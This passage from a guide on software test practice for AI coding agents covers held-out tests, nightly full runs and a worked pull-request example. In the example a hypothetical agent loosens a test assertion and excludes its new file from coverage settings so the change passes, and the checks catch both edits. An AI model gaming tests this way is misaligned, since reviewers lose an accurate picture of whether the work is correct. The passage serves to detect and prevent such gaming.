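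A team can slow this down by running the held-out tests only once, just before the merge, and sending failures to a person, who can tell the agent which requirement was broken ("the discount exceeds the cap") without revealing the test's input. Once the agent has seen a held-out test, the team can move it into the visible suite, where it still guards against regressions, and write a new one. Published tests have the same problem on a larger scale. Yu and colleagues released their strengthened tests, which lets other researchers check the results but may also expose future models to the tests during training.

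### Periodic full runs

The team has to run the whole suite from time to time, for example every night on the main branch, to find out whether test selection has left out a test that mattered. Held-out tests and approval rules don't show this. If a test passed the night before and fails now, selection may have wrongly skipped it. The team first reruns the test to rule out flakiness, then checks whether CI selected it for the pull request that broke it.

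The team can find that pull request by running the failing test on the version halfway through the day's merges, then repeating this with the half that contains the break. If it merged 40 pull requests that day, six runs are enough, because each run halves the list and 2⁶ = 64, which is more than 40.

A nightly full run adds little GPU time compared with what test selection saves. At ByteDance, a selected run used 28.6% of the GPU time of a full one. With 40 pull requests a day, selected runs would use as much GPU time as 11.4 full runs (40 × 0.286). Adding a nightly full run would raise that to 12.4, compared with 40 if every test ran on every pull request.

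The main drawback of a nightly full run is that a fault can remain on the main branch for up to a day while other developers build on it, so the team should release only versions that have passed a full run. A nightly run can also miss a selection error that a later pull request happens to fix. Running the full suite on a small random sample of pull requests avoids this and gives a better estimate of how often selection fails.

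Full runs should also produce a new coverage report, with no results carried forward from earlier runs. But a full run only includes the current tests, so if an agent has deleted or loosened one, the run won't show what the original would have caught.

### One pull request through a combined procedure

Suppose the online shop wants to raise its discount cap from 40 to 50 dollars and add a report of the orders that reach the cap. The team uses this procedure:

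1. A person writes the request, and a second agent writes held-out tests from it.
2. The coding agent makes the change. It can propose test edits and report a test that seems wrong.
3. CI runs a workflow from the main branch, with the main branch's coverage settings, on the tests that the selection tool chooses.
4. A script compares the old and new tests and asks a test owner to approve any edit that could weaken them.
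5. CI runs the held-out tests once, just before the merge.
6. The full suite runs every night, and the shop releases only versions that pass.

The agent changes the cap correctly and puts the report in a new file with 30 countable lines that no test runs. It also makes two edits that help the pull request pass. In `test_half`, it replaces `price == 160` with `price < 200`, and in `.coveragerc`, it excludes the new file from coverage.

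Before the change, the tests ran 790 of the shop's 970 countable lines (81.4%). The agent's exclusion would keep coverage at 81.4%, above the 80% threshold. Step 3 catches the changed exclusion because the workflow restores the old settings and counts the new file's 30 lines. Coverage is then 790 of 1,000 lines, or 79%, and the gate blocks the merge. The agent removes the exclusion and writes tests that run all 30 lines and check the report's contents, which raises coverage to 82%.

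**Step 4 catches the loosened assertion.** The script reports that an exact comparison has become a range, and the agent gives the new cap as its reason. The test owner agrees that the old price is out of date but sees from the request that a 200-dollar order with the code `HALF` should now cost exactly 150 dollars. The agent changes the assertion to `price == 150`, and the owner approves it. The held-out tests in step 5 check for the same price, so they pass. They would have failed if the agent had typed 60 instead of 50 for the cap, even if the owner had overlooked a matching mistake in `test_half`.

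The pull request still contains a fault. The shop calculates refunds in a separate function with its own copy of the 40-dollar cap, so a customer who paid 150 dollars would get 160 back. An existing test compares the refund with the price paid, but the selection tool skipped it because the tool's hand-written map links the discount code only to the discount tests. Step 6 runs the full suite that night, and the skipped test exposes the fault before the shop releases the change.

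The team adds the refund test to the map and asks the agent to fix the failure. The agent makes both functions use the same cap, and the refund test passes unchanged. If the agent had instead changed the test to expect a 160-dollar refund, step 4 would have sent that edit to the test owner.
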